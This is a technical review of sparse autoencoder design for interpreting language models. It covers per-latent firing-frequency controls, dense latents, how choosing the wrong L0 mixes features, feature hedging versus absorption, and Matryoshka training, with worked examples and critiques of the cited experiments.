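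Common training practice reduces some of the variation between batches. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) mixes tokens from different documents in a buffer of a million before forming batches, to avoid unstable training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which trains BatchTopK autoencoders among others, removes start-of-text tokens and discards vectors more than ten times a reference length. For BatchTopK, this filtering also changes how the budget is shared, because start-of-text tokens need almost no latents and extremely long vectors can have pre-activations so large that they take far more than their share.

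## Controlling how often each latent fires

BatchTopK limits only the total number of active latents in a batch, so one latent can fire on every input while another never fires. Other designs set a target for how often each latent fires across inputs, rather than limiting how many latents fire on each input.

### Targets in older autoencoders

Andrew Ng's Stanford lecture notes, *Sparse Autoencoder* (2011), use hidden units whose output lies between 0 and 1. Training pulls each unit's mean output over the training set toward a small target ρ, typically 0.05. If ρ̂ᵢ is the mean for unit i, the penalty is

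$$\sum_i \left(\rho \ln\frac{\rho}{\hat\rho_i} + (1-\rho)\ln\frac{1-\rho}{1-\hat\rho_i}\right)$$

Each term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the mean equals the target. With a target of 0.05, a mean of 0.2 gives 0.05 ln 0.25 + 0.95 ln 1.1875, or about 0.094. The penalty grows without limit as the mean approaches zero, so it makes nearly inactive units more active.

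However, a unit's mean output doesn't determine how often it fires. A unit that outputs 1 on 5% of inputs has the same mean as one that outputs 0.05 on every input, and neither is penalized. The formula also requires a mean below 1, but the mean of ReLU activations can be 1 or more. The penalty isn't used at test time, and a unit's output for one input doesn't depend on any other input.

Makhzani and Frey, who had introduced TopK for images, directly controlled how often each unit fires in *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (2015). For each unit, their autoencoder keeps a fixed percentage of the largest values in a mini-batch and sets the rest to zero. At 5% and a batch of 100 images, each unit keeps five values, and gradients pass only through those five. At test time they switched the rule off and used every positive value, so the activations don't depend on the batch. But a unit may then fire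 on far more than 5% of inputs, because it keeps positive values that training would have set to zero.

### Feature Choice

Ayonrinde applied the same kind of rule to language models under the name Feature Choice. Each latent fires on the m inputs where its pre-activation is largest. For the made-up inputs A, B and C with m = 1, this gives:

| Input | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | L0 |
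|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every latent has its largest value on A, so all four fire on A and none fires on B or C. The autoencoder therefore reconstructs both B and C as the shared offset b. Latent 4 fires on A with a value of only 1, while latent 1's value of 6 on C is set to zero. If A were not in the batch, latent 1 would fire on C.

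If the decoder directions are perpendicular and each pre-activation is the true strength of a feature, the total squared error is 72.18. If BatchTopK also kept four entries, they would be 9, 7, 6 and 5, and the error would be 37.18. The extra error of 35 comes from guaranteeing latent 4 a place.

Larger batches make such cases rarer. A feature that occurs on one token in 100,000 appears in only about one in 65 batches of 1,536 tokens, the batch size Ayonrinde used. If the feature's latent must fire in every batch, it will nearly always fire on tokens without the feature. Ayonrinde therefore recommends batches large enough that each latent is expected to fire every few batches.

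The minimum batch size needed for every latent to fire also grows with the autoencoder's width. With a mean L0 of 32, a batch needs at least 768 inputs for each of 24,576 latents to fire at least once, and more than a million inputs for 34 million latents.

### Unequal budgets

Giving every latent the same m assumes that all features are equally common. Ayonrinde examined the autoencoders that Gao and colleagues had published and found that firing frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, the pattern in which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. Feature Choice therefore usually gives the latent ranked i by frequency a budget of

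$$m_i \propto \frac{1}{(i + \beta)^{\alpha}}$$

For GPT-2 Small, α is about 1 and β is about 6.8. The latent ranked first gets about 14 times the budget of the one ranked 100th, which gets about 94 times the budget of the one ranked 10,000th.

The fitted curve overestimates how often the rarest latents fire. Ayonrinde calls a latent "dying" if it is in the least active quarter and fires less than 60% as often as the curve predicts. The first training phase uses Mutual Choice and adds a loss that trains dying latents the way TopK's auxiliary loss trains dead ones. The second phase switches to Feature Choice and drops the auxiliary losses.

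These experiments used autoencoders with 3,072 to 24,576 latents on layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, which is 4 to 32 times the width of the layer's 768-dimensional vectors. Zipf-shaped budgets beat equal ones by more than 10% in loss recovered. Ayonrinde takes this as further evidence that true features differ in how common they are. But the comparison may favour the Zipf shape if both versions started from Mutual Choice autoencoders, whose latents already fire at very unequal rates.

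Ayonrinde's paper also reports no dead latents at about 6,000, 16 million and 34 million latents. The two larger widths are far outside the range described in its experimental set-up. With a batch of 1,536, an average of about 22,000 latents would have to be active per input for all 34 million to fire at least once per batch. The claim is much more plausible for the smaller autoencoders, where the rule can easily guarantee that every latent fires.

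### Does forcing a latent to fire make it meaningful?

A latent that would otherwise die benefits from firing because it then receives a gradient. That gradient turns the latent's decoder direction toward the part of the input missing from the reconstruction. This can improve the match between the direction and the latent's feature when that feature is present, but if the latent fires only to fill its quota, the update pulls the direction toward reconstruction error unrelated to the feature.

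A count of dead latents can't distinguish these outcomes. Ayonrinde suspects that many latents revived by earlier methods were still not properly used. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a synthetic test in which autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features. The test didn't examine forced firing, but its result is a reason to check what latents represent as well as whether they are active.

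On a single prompt, requiring each latent to fire on a fixed number of inputs would force a latent for Arabic script to fire even if the prompt is in English. For single tokens or sequences, Ayonrinde suggests replacing the ranking with a fixed threshold, as in JumpReLU. A latent then doesn't have to fire on every prompt, but its firing rate may differ from the rate in training.

### Adjusting biases toward target frequencies

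Chen and colleagues control frequency without ranking inputs. Their method adjusts each latent's encoder bias according to how often it has recently fired. Gradient descent trains the other parameters on the reconstruction error alone.

The method divides the latents into groups of equal size, each with its own target frequency p. Every 50 training steps, it measures each latent's firing frequency p̂ᵢ and its largest recent pre-activation rᵢ, then updates the bias cᵢ:

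$$c_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} \max(c_i - \gamma_- r_i,\; -1) & \text{if } \hat p_i > p \\ \min(c_i + \gamma_+ \bar r,\; 0) & \text{if } \hat p_i < 10^{-6} \\ c_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here r̄ is the average of the largest pre-activations in the group, excluding latents that never fired, and the two γs set the step sizes. If γ₋ is 0.1 and an overactive latent's largest pre-activation is 0.6, its bias falls by 0.06. The bias limits of −1 and 0 suit inputs scaled to length 1. Because the bias can't fall below −1, a few latents for very common features can keep firing above their target.

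The target firing rate acts as a ceiling, since the method raises a latent's bias only when that latent has almost stopped firing. The main experiments used ten groups of latents, with targets from 10% down to 0.1%. If all 66,000 latents fired exactly at their targets, mean L0 would be about 1,600. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the method was about as sparse as TopK with k = 300, so most latents must have fired well below their targets.

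Unlike Feature Choice, this method never makes an activation depend on the other inputs in the batch, although recent inputs do influence the bias.

Ten groups gave a better trade-off between error and sparsity than a single group across all the layers and datasets tested. Changing the number of groups or the lowest target had little effect, as long as there were at least about ten groups and the highest target was high enough. A highest target of 5% led to larger errors, probably because it suppressed common features. Chen and colleagues recommend setting it between 10% and 50%.

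They also trained each design three times from different random starting points and looked for latents with close counterparts in every run. Their method was more consistent than TopK, but L1 training was even more consistent in three of four comparisons. The comparisons covered only the top 0.3% or 0.05% of latents, about 200 or 33 of the 66,000, so they provide little evidence about typical latents.

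### The recovery guarantee and its assumptions

Chen and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of their method recovers every true feature with high probability. After a limited number of training steps, each feature has at least one latent whose direction matches it almost exactly. This result is much stronger than a low reconstruction error, but it depends on assumptions about both the data and the training.

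The assumptions about the data are as follows:

- Each input is a sum of a small number of features with positive strengths, and the feature directions are random.
- All features occur about equally often, and each is reasonably strong on enough of the inputs that contain it.
- Two features rarely occur together. Among the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature must be far below 1/√n, where n is now the number of features.

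The limit on co-occurrence is probably the hardest to satisfy in language. With 65,536 features, 1/√n is about 0.4%, but every text about a pig is also about a mammal. In a synthetic test with 256 features, the share of features recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or about 6%.

The theorem covers training for a single group of latents whose bias stays fixed. Chen and colleagues justify this by showing that the pre-activations keep roughly the same bell-shaped distribution during the steps covered by the proof, so a fixed bias holds the firing frequency steady. The theorem also assumes that each latent contributes very little to the reconstruction. Each latent then learns independently, and many may learn the same feature.

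Because of that independence, the theorem's formula requires roughly 384 million latents to recover 384 features at a target frequency of 1%, with three equally strong features per input. In simulations with ordinary training, at most three latents per feature were enough. Once one latent reconstructs a feature, that feature disappears from the error and other latents stop learning it. The theorem leaves out this interaction, so it doesn't explain why the method works at practical widths.

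The theory helps explain the use of groups. It predicts that a latent learns a feature best when the latent's target frequency is between the feature's frequency and roughly the square root of that frequency. For a feature that appears on one token in 10,000, that means a target between 0.01% and about 1%. In simulations with two classes of features, an autoencoder with a single group recovered far fewer of the rarer features once they occurred less than 30% as often as the common ones. With several groups, it still recovered many of them when they occurred less than 10% as often. Using several groups had no clear advantage over using one when the features differed in strength instead of frequency.

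### Why some latents fire very often

Many autoencoders contain latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. These are often called dense or high-frequency latents. Neither a fixed k nor an L0 penalty prevents them, because both control only the mean firing frequency across latents.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind added a term to JumpReLU's L0 penalty that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. Such a penalty can be written as

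$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \hat p_i \left(1 + \frac{\hat p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

The frequency p̂ᵢ is an estimate from the current batch, and p₀ sets the frequency at which the extra term becomes important. With p₀ at 10%, the penalty per firing is almost the ordinary one for a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens, and six times the ordinary one for a latent that fires on 50%. The other inputs in the batch therefore affect how strongly training discourages a latent from firing, but they don't change its activation on a given input.

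The squared term alone would push all latents toward the same frequency, because minimising the sum of squared frequencies for a fixed mean also minimises their variance. Smith and colleagues note that this removes rare latents as well as common ones. Including the ordinary L0 term keeps the lower part of the distribution close to its usual shape.

In tests on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using autoencoders with about 131,000 latents, the combined penalty largely eliminated high-frequency latents and barely changed the rest of the frequency distribution. At equal L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the ordinary JumpReLU penalty but still compared well with TopK and Gated autoencoders.

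The effect on interpretability depends on how one averages the scores. A few hundred dense latents among 131,000 barely change a plain average, although they may account for a large share of all activations. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case in which most latents detect specific pairs of words while a small number of uninterpretable ones do all the reconstruction. This autoencoder would get an excellent average score, so they also weighted each latent's score by how often the latent fires.

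The unweighted averages showed no clear pattern. In the weighted averages, the new penalty tended to do better than the ordinary one, although Gated autoencoders seemed best at low L0. At high L0, the new penalty's scores rose as more latents fired, which the researchers couldn't explain. They had not tested the autoencoders on practical tasks such as steering a model, and they were unsure whether removing dense latents is desirable.

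### Artefacts or real features?

Gao and colleagues found that the ten densest latents in GPT-2 Small often included pairs with nearly opposite decoder directions, and that the less active latent of each pair seemed uninterpretable. They suggested that optimisation had partly failed, leaving the less active latent to cancel false activations of the other.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue that dense latents reflect something real in the language model. They trained an autoencoder on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed all the directions spanned by its dense latents from the model's vectors, and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. The new autoencoder learned far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. The result held at widths of 16,384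 and 32,768. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, removing those directions should have made little difference.

Opposite pairs also have a less troubling explanation. Latent activations can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens belong to such pairs, and Sun and colleagues found similar patterns in GPT-2 and in both TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders. A related workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that the two latents of a pair never fire together. So one latent can't be cancelling the other's false activations, at least in the autoencoders studied in that paper.

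Sun and colleagues identified what several kinds of dense latent represent:

- Position latents follow the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. A model needs this information at every token, so frequent firing makes sense.
- Alphabet latents raise or lower the probability of words with a certain first letter. One fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R.
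- Some latents lie along directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Removing one of these directions changed how confident the predictions were. The effect shrank when the researchers froze the model's final rescaling of its vectors, which suggests that the model adjusts its confidence through that step.

Another kind of latent seems to change meaning from text to text. One pair in layer 12 switched between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one passage, and between healthcare and press conferences in another. Steering the model toward either latent often moved its text toward the topic that latent had tracked in the passage. A language model judged which latent each continuation fitted, using examples of the latents' activations. For the 11 best pairs, it labeled 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same passage, but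 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

This makes low automated interpretability scores weaker evidence against dense latents. These scores measure how well one description fits a latent everywhere, so a latent whose meaning depends on the passage would score badly even if the model uses it. The steering results don't establish that dense latents work this way, because the latents could instead represent some general property that is hard to put into words.

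Dense latents can reflect real information in the model's vectors without each being a true feature. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that the space they span stays much the same across random starting points, but the individual latents change. It may therefore be safer to interpret the whole space than any single latent.

The number of dense latents also depends on the autoencoder's design. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained binary autoencoders and transcoders, whose activations could only be 0 or 1. (A transcoder predicts a component's output from its input.) In one layer of SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, no latent of the ordinary transcoder fired on more than 10% of tokens, while the most active binary latent fired on over half.

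The binary latents had a higher unweighted average interpretability score, but often a lower one when latents were weighted by how often they fired. Quirke and colleagues suspect that information normally carried by small differences in activation moved into dense, uninterpretable latents.

A penalty on high frequency could lead an autoencoder to replace one latent that fires on 40% of tokens with eight that each fire on a different 5%. Mean L0 would stay the same and no latent would exceed 10%, but the eight might be no easier to understand. Smith and colleagues raise this possibility. A reader of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, their account of the experiment, commented that if dense latents represent a space that the model uses constantly, dividing them up could improve interpretability scores while making the dictionary a less accurate description of the model.

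## What happens when the sparsity target is wrong

Every design needs a value for mean L0, which the designer sets directly or through a coefficient in the loss. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that each combination of dictionary and training set has a correct L0, and that autoencoders trained below or above it learn directions that mix several features. Researchers often train at several values and plot the reconstruction error at each, treating any fairly low L0 as equally good.

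### Toy models with a known L0

Their smaller toy model has five perpendicular features in a 20-dimensional space. Each feature is present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 (the average number of features present) is 2. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another.

A BatchTopK autoencoder trained at an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. The researchers trained another at an L0 of 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents per input. They started it from the correct solution, so any error had to come from training. The latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a positive component of feature 0, but no component of each other's features. When the researchers changed the correlation to −0.4, these latents gained a negative component of feature 0 instead. With no correlation, the features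 didn't mix.

Mixing increased with the strength of the correlation and with the gap between the autoencoder's L0 and the true L0. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features.

Negative correlations are common in language because most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that includes a negative component of the Harry Potter feature. Steering a language model with this latent would push it toward French poetry but also away from Harry Potter. The opposite of a feature's direction may not correspond to any concept.

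The larger toy model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between features and a true L0 of 11. The autoencoder learned the features exactly when its L0 was set to 11. With an L0 of 5, every latent contained parts of other features, and the latents for common features were affected most. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but others were mixtures of features.

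The damage at 18 probably occurs because BatchTopK must activate an average of 18 latents per input, while the inputs contain an average of only 11 features. About seven latents per input therefore fire without a feature of their own. Training then favours directions that make these extra activations useful, for example by splitting one feature between several latents.

### Why a mixed latent lowers the error

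An L1 penalty can cause latents to mix features that occur together, because mixing them reduces the penalty. BatchTopK has no such penalty, so here latents mix features because this reduces the reconstruction error.

Take two perpendicular features with directions u₁ and u₀, each of length 1, and an autoencoder with one latent. Half the inputs contain feature 1 alone and half contain both features, all at strength 1. Let the latent's direction be tilted from u₁ toward u₀ by an angle θ:

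$$v = \cos\theta \, u_1 + \sin\theta \, u_0$$

If the activation is the input's projection onto v, the squared error is the input's squared length minus the square of the activation. For an input with feature 1 alone, that is 1 − cos²θ, or sin²θ. For an input with both, it is 2 − (cos θ + sin θ)², or 1 − sin 2θ. The mean error is therefore

$$E(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sin^2\theta + 1 - \sin 2\theta\right)$$

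This is lowest when tan 2θ = 2, at an angle of about 32°.

| Input | Error with a pure feature 1 latent | Error with a 32° tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 alone | 0 | 0.28 |
| Both features | 1 | 0.11 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.19 |

The pure latent reconstructs feature 1 correctly but misses feature 0 completely. The tilted latent makes a small error on every input, but its mean error is less than half the pure latent's.

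Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the same incentive exists with any number of perpendicular features, for a TopK autoencoder that has no biases and uses the same directions to encode and decode. Suppose that on a share P of inputs, latent i fires and feature j is present, but latent j misses the top k. If latent i tilts by a small amount ε toward feature j, the mean squared error changes by about

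$$-2\varepsilon \, P \; \mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]$$

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the strengths of the two features, averaged over those inputs. On all other inputs the error grows at most in proportion to ε², which is negligible for a small tilt. The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum of the error, and gradient descent moves away from it, as happened in the five-feature model.

The condition holds whenever some input has more than k features. With ordinary TopK, this can happen even if k equals the average number of features, since some inputs usually have more than the average. A TopK autoencoder may therefore need a k above the true L0, whereas BatchTopK can give extra latents to inputs with more features. The researchers didn't test TopK separately, but they expect their results to apply to it.

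### Where negative components come from

The formula can't explain the negative components. Feature strengths are positive, so the error always falls when a latent tilts toward the missing feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that the tilt reverses for anti-correlated features, but this doesn't follow from their proof. A likely explanation for the negative components is the offset b, which the proof leaves out.

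In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained single-latent autoencoders on two features. The latent mainly tracked feature 1, so feature 0 had no latent of its own. If the encoder ignores feature 0 completely, the autoencoder can reconstruct only one fixed amount of it when the latent is off, using the offset, and another when the latent is on. The error is lowest when each amount equals the average strength of feature 0 across the inputs where the latent is in that state. The latent's decoder direction has to supply the difference between the two amounts.

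| Relation between the features | Feature 0 present when feature 1 is | Feature 0 present when feature 1 is not | Best offset | Best component in the latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Feature 0 occurs only with feature 1 | 20% | 0% | 0 | +0.2 |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Anti-correlated | 10% | 20% | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The signs in the trained autoencoders matched those in the last column of the table. With independent features, the latent learned only feature 1, and the offset contained feature 0 at a strength of 0.2. The amounts can differ from the table because the encoder tilts too. For example, when feature 0 occurred only with feature 1, feature 0's share of the latent was about a quarter of feature 1's.

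A stronger L1 penalty removed the mixing for positively correlated features, because a latent tilted toward feature 0 also fires when feature 0 occurs alone. It didn't help with anti-correlated features or with a feature that occurs only alongside another, because there the tilt doesn't make the latent fire more often.

When L0 is low, the missing feature may have its own latent, but on some inputs the budget is too small to include that latent. The effect on the other latents is similar.

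### Plots of sparsity against reconstruction

In the fifty-feature model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared the autoencoder trained at an L0 of 5 with the correct dictionary, also limited to an average of 5 active latents. The mean squared error was 2.73 for the trained autoencoder and 4.88 for the correct dictionary. Trained autoencoders also reconstructed the input better than the correct dictionary at other L0 values below 11.

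Designers commonly judge a new sparsity rule by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the lower curve. Below the true L0, they would reject a perfect dictionary in favour of one that mixes features, because the mixed dictionary has lower error.

This weakens some of the evidence for the designs described earlier. For example, Bussmann and colleagues' comparisons on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B used a k of at most 64, but according to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the correct L0 for that layer is around 200 to 250. If so, BatchTopK's lower error could come from better features, more mixing, or both. Comparisons are more informative at or above the correct L0, where the correct dictionary no longer has a higher error than a mixed one.

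Reconstruction can be misleading for other reasons. In the synthetic tests in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of the four designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered few of the true features, even with hyperparameters matched to the data. On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's larger synthetic benchmark, stronger correlations between features raised the explained variance but slightly lowered the F1 score, as one would expect if the autoencoders reduced their error by mixing features.

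### Starting too sparse or too dense

A designer who doesn't know the right L0 could change it during training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried this on the fifty-feature model, moving L0 steadily to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps, then holding it there for another 5,000. An autoencoder that started at an L0 of 20 learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 still had many incorrect latents at the end.

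They suggest that the mixed latents learned at a low L0 form a local minimum that is hard to leave. At a high L0, the reconstruction error doesn't favour mixtures over the correct features in the same way, so training can still correct the latents. The sparse start might have recovered further with more than 5,000 steps at the correct L0, but the experiment didn't test this.

Some existing training methods already start less sparse than their target and become sparser during training. Makhzani and Frey lower k, and Anthropic gradually raises the sparsity coefficient. The toy result suggests that such schedules may also keep the directions that latents learn from being distorted.

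### Decoder similarity as a diagnostic

In a language model, nobody knows the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose finding it from the average similarity between decoder directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(v_i, v_j)\right|$$

where m is the number of latents. If several latents contain part of the same feature, their directions become more alike. For example, two latents that are otherwise perpendicular but each have a component of 0.3 along a shared feature have a cosine similarity of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The absolute value matters because negative mixing also makes directions less perpendicular.

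In the 50-feature model, the average was lowest at the true L0 of 11 with both BatchTopK and JumpReLU. It was still lowest at roughly 11 when the researchers represented the 50 features in 40 dimensions so that their directions had to overlap.

To use the measure, a designer trains autoencoders at a range of L0 values and compares them. The researchers also tried adjusting L0 automatically during a single run. This method worked well on toy data but needed a lot of tuning on language models, because the measure is noisy, responds slowly, and barely changes just above the correct L0.

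### Tests on Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, using 500 million tokens for each. They compared decoder similarity with results on a benchmark of more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a simple classifier can detect a concept from a few latents.

On layer 7 of the Llama model, decoder similarity had a clear minimum, much as it did in the toy model. On layer 5 of Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but was almost flat over a wide range above that, with the minimum somewhere in the flat part. Both curves had an elbow near an L0 of 200, just above the point where similarity began to rise sharply, and probing worked best at about the same L0.

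On layer 12 of Gemma, BatchTopK and JumpReLU gave similar results at low L0. At high L0, JumpReLU's decoder similarity rose much less than BatchTopK's, and its probing scores were much better.

The difference may arise because JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent, while BatchTopK has one cut-off for all of them. At an L0 of 750, the projections of inputs onto BatchTopK's decoder directions were mostly closer to zero than at an L0 of 200, which suggests less mixing, but a separate group of projections was very large. The researchers suspect that an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents and still too low for others. JumpReLU's thresholds also varied more between latents as L0 increased, as expected if each threshold was adjusting to suit its latent.

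Most public autoencoders with an L0 listed on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, have an L0 below 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse. However, they tested only a few layers of two small models, and the correct L0 also depends on the number of latents, so an estimate for Gemma may not hold for other autoencoders.

The probing scores are weaker evidence of mixing than decoder similarity is. Even a perfect dictionary would probably score badly at a low L0, because the limit on active latents would often exclude the one for the concept being probed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a higher L0 increased recall and reduced precision on their synthetic benchmark, so a probing peak at a moderate L0 could partly reflect that trade-off.

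This probing benchmark can also locate the peak only roughly. In a later audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that a version with 113 datasets was the most reliable of the measures tested and clearly separated autoencoders with k = 50 from those with k = 100. But when the classifier used 16 latents, as in the layer 12 test, each of three training runs gave a different winner among four similar Matryoshka autoencoders. The benchmark can therefore support the claim that an L0 of 10 is much too low, but probably can't distinguish 200 from 250. A more basic problem is that a good score doesn't establish that the latents are true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, frozen random baselines matched fully trained autoencoders on sparse probing.

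Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend decoder similarity mainly for ruling out clearly wrong sparsity targets, especially ones that are too low. They consider it most useful for models of biology or chemistry, where labelled probing tasks may not exist. They also assume that each feature is a single direction, and didn't study how different kinds of correlation affect the result.

The 2026 synthetic benchmark provides some further support, though it comes from the same two researchers. The benchmark has 16,384 features, with 34 present on average, and the autoencoders have 4,096 latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that 25 was a good L0 for most designs. A value below 34 makes sense because the autoencoders can't represent every feature. But the correct L0 removes only one source of error. No design recovered the features perfectly at any L0 tested, and the best mean F1 was about 0.88,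 compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained directly on the labelled data.

### Too few latents: feature hedging

Latents can also mix features when the dictionary has fewer latents than there are features. Chanin and colleagues call this mixing feature hedging, and *Sparse but Wrong* treats mixing at a low L0 as a version of the same problem.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training it. They gave the same extra training to a copy without the new latents. If an old latent contains part of a feature that then gets its own latent, the old latent should lose that part. They therefore measured how much the old latents' decoder directions differed between the two versions along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the difference expected along random directions.

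On Gemma-2-2b, hedging was much stronger with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present with 65,536. BatchTopK autoencoders showed more hedging than L1 autoencoders. A very low L0 increased hedging in BatchTopK autoencoders only slightly compared with the effect of width. This small effect doesn't necessarily conflict with *Sparse but Wrong*, because the hedging test detects features that gain a new latent, and may miss features whose existing latents are kept inactive by the low L0.

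In one case, the researchers added a single latent to an L1 autoencoder with 8,192 latents. The new latent fired on links to style sheets in web pages. Of the original latents, the one that lost the most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links. It had apparently been representing part of a more specific feature that had no latent of its own.

Width also changes the correct L0. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with only 25 latents on the fifty-feature model, decoder similarity was lowest near an L0 of 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are present on average. Even at that L0, the latents contained parts of the less common features.

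### Absorption and composition in wide dictionaries

Adding latents reduces hedging but makes absorption worse. In absorption, a "pig" latent's decoder direction comes to include the mammal direction, and the "mammal" latent stays off for pigs. Suppose the pig and mammal features are perpendicular and both present at strength 1. If the "pig" latent's decoder direction points halfway between them, an activation of 1.41 reconstructs both exactly, with one active latent instead of two.

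The "mammal" latent needs a negative component of "pig" in its encoder direction to stay off for pigs, but its decoder direction can remain correct. Chanin and colleagues give a similar example of a latent for American cities that doesn't fire on New York or Detroit.

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reconstruction error | Pressure toward sparsity |
| Features affected | Any correlated features | A general feature and a specific case of it |
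| Latents available | At least one feature has no latent | Both features have latents |
| Effect on the general latent | Encoder and decoder both include part of the other feature | Encoder excludes the specific case; decoder stays correct |
| Effect of more latents | Less hedging | More absorption |

Wide dictionaries can also combine features that are independent. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes data in which each input has one of three colours and one of three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can give each colour and each shape its own latent, with two active per input. A dictionary with nine can represent every combination, such as "blue square", with only one active per input.

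Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training a second, smaller autoencoder (a meta-SAE) on the decoder directions of the first. They found that latents in wide autoencoders were often combinations. For example, the meta-SAE broke down a latent for Einstein into parts that stood for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. Wider autoencoders also contained some new latents that improved reconstruction when added to narrower autoencoders, which showed that the narrower ones were incomplete.

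These results suggest that the correct L0 depends on what counts as a feature. In the example with colours and shapes, the true L0 is 2 if colours and shapes are the features and 1 if their combinations are. Leask and colleagues doubt that any dictionary size gives a uniquely correct set of units and recommend trying several sizes for the task at hand.

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, tried to prevent combined latents by training a meta-SAE alongside the main autoencoder and penalising decoder directions that the meta-SAE could easily reconstruct. On one layer of GPT-2 large, this reduced the average correlation between latents' firing by 7.5% and raised an automated interpretability score from 0.230 to 0.248. One latent for "too" split into one for "excessively" and one for "also". However, squared error rose by 9.3%, and a stronger penalty made the latents' firing more correlated instead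 of less. Making decoder directions less alike therefore doesn't always help, which is also a reason to be cautious about using decoder similarity as a diagnostic. Levinson used a fixed L0 of 64, so the experiment doesn't show whether a higher L0 would have separated the same latents without a penalty. The results on the larger Gemma 2 9B were preliminary.

### Matryoshka training and its costs

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, address absorption by making several nested parts of the dictionary reconstruct the input on their own. For example, the first 128 latents might form the smallest part, the first 512 the next, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The reconstruction loss is a sum over the parts:

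$$L(x) = \sum_{s} \beta_s \, \lVert x - \hat{x}_s \rVert^2$$

Here x̂ₛ is the reconstruction from the first s latents, and the weights βₛ are all 1 in the standard version. Suppose the smallest group of latents contains "mammal" but not "pig". If "mammal" stays off for pigs, that group reconstructs them badly, so absorption now increases the loss. General features also tend to end up in the smallest group because they help reconstruct more inputs.

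However, the smallest part is a very narrow dictionary, so it is prone to hedging. According to Chanin and colleagues, Matryoshka training therefore trades absorption for hedging. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to a general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it, so their remedy is to balance the two. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific cases of it, a weight of 0.25 on the inner part made the two effects roughly cancel, and the autoencoder learned the features almost perfectly.

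They also tested the idea on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, with five nested parts of 128 to 32,768 latents. The largest part had a weight of 1, and each smaller part's weight was a fixed multiple of the next larger part's. A multiple of about 0.75, which gives the smallest part a weight of 0.32, did better on sparse probing than either standard Matryoshka training or an ordinary autoencoder. It also did better on Targeted Probe Perturbation, which measures whether removing the latents most important for one concept leaves classifiers for other concepts working. But Chanin later found that this measure can get worse as an autoencoder trains, and advised against using it. The researchers don't expect a single set of weights to balance hedging and absorption for every feature.

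The synthetic benchmark gives clearer evidence for Matryoshka training in general, because the true features are known. A Matryoshka autoencoder had the best F1 score, about 0.88, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that its decoder directions also matched the features most closely. However, it reconstructed inputs poorly, and many of its latents died at low L0. An auxiliary loss for each nested part left fewer dead latents but didn't eliminate them.

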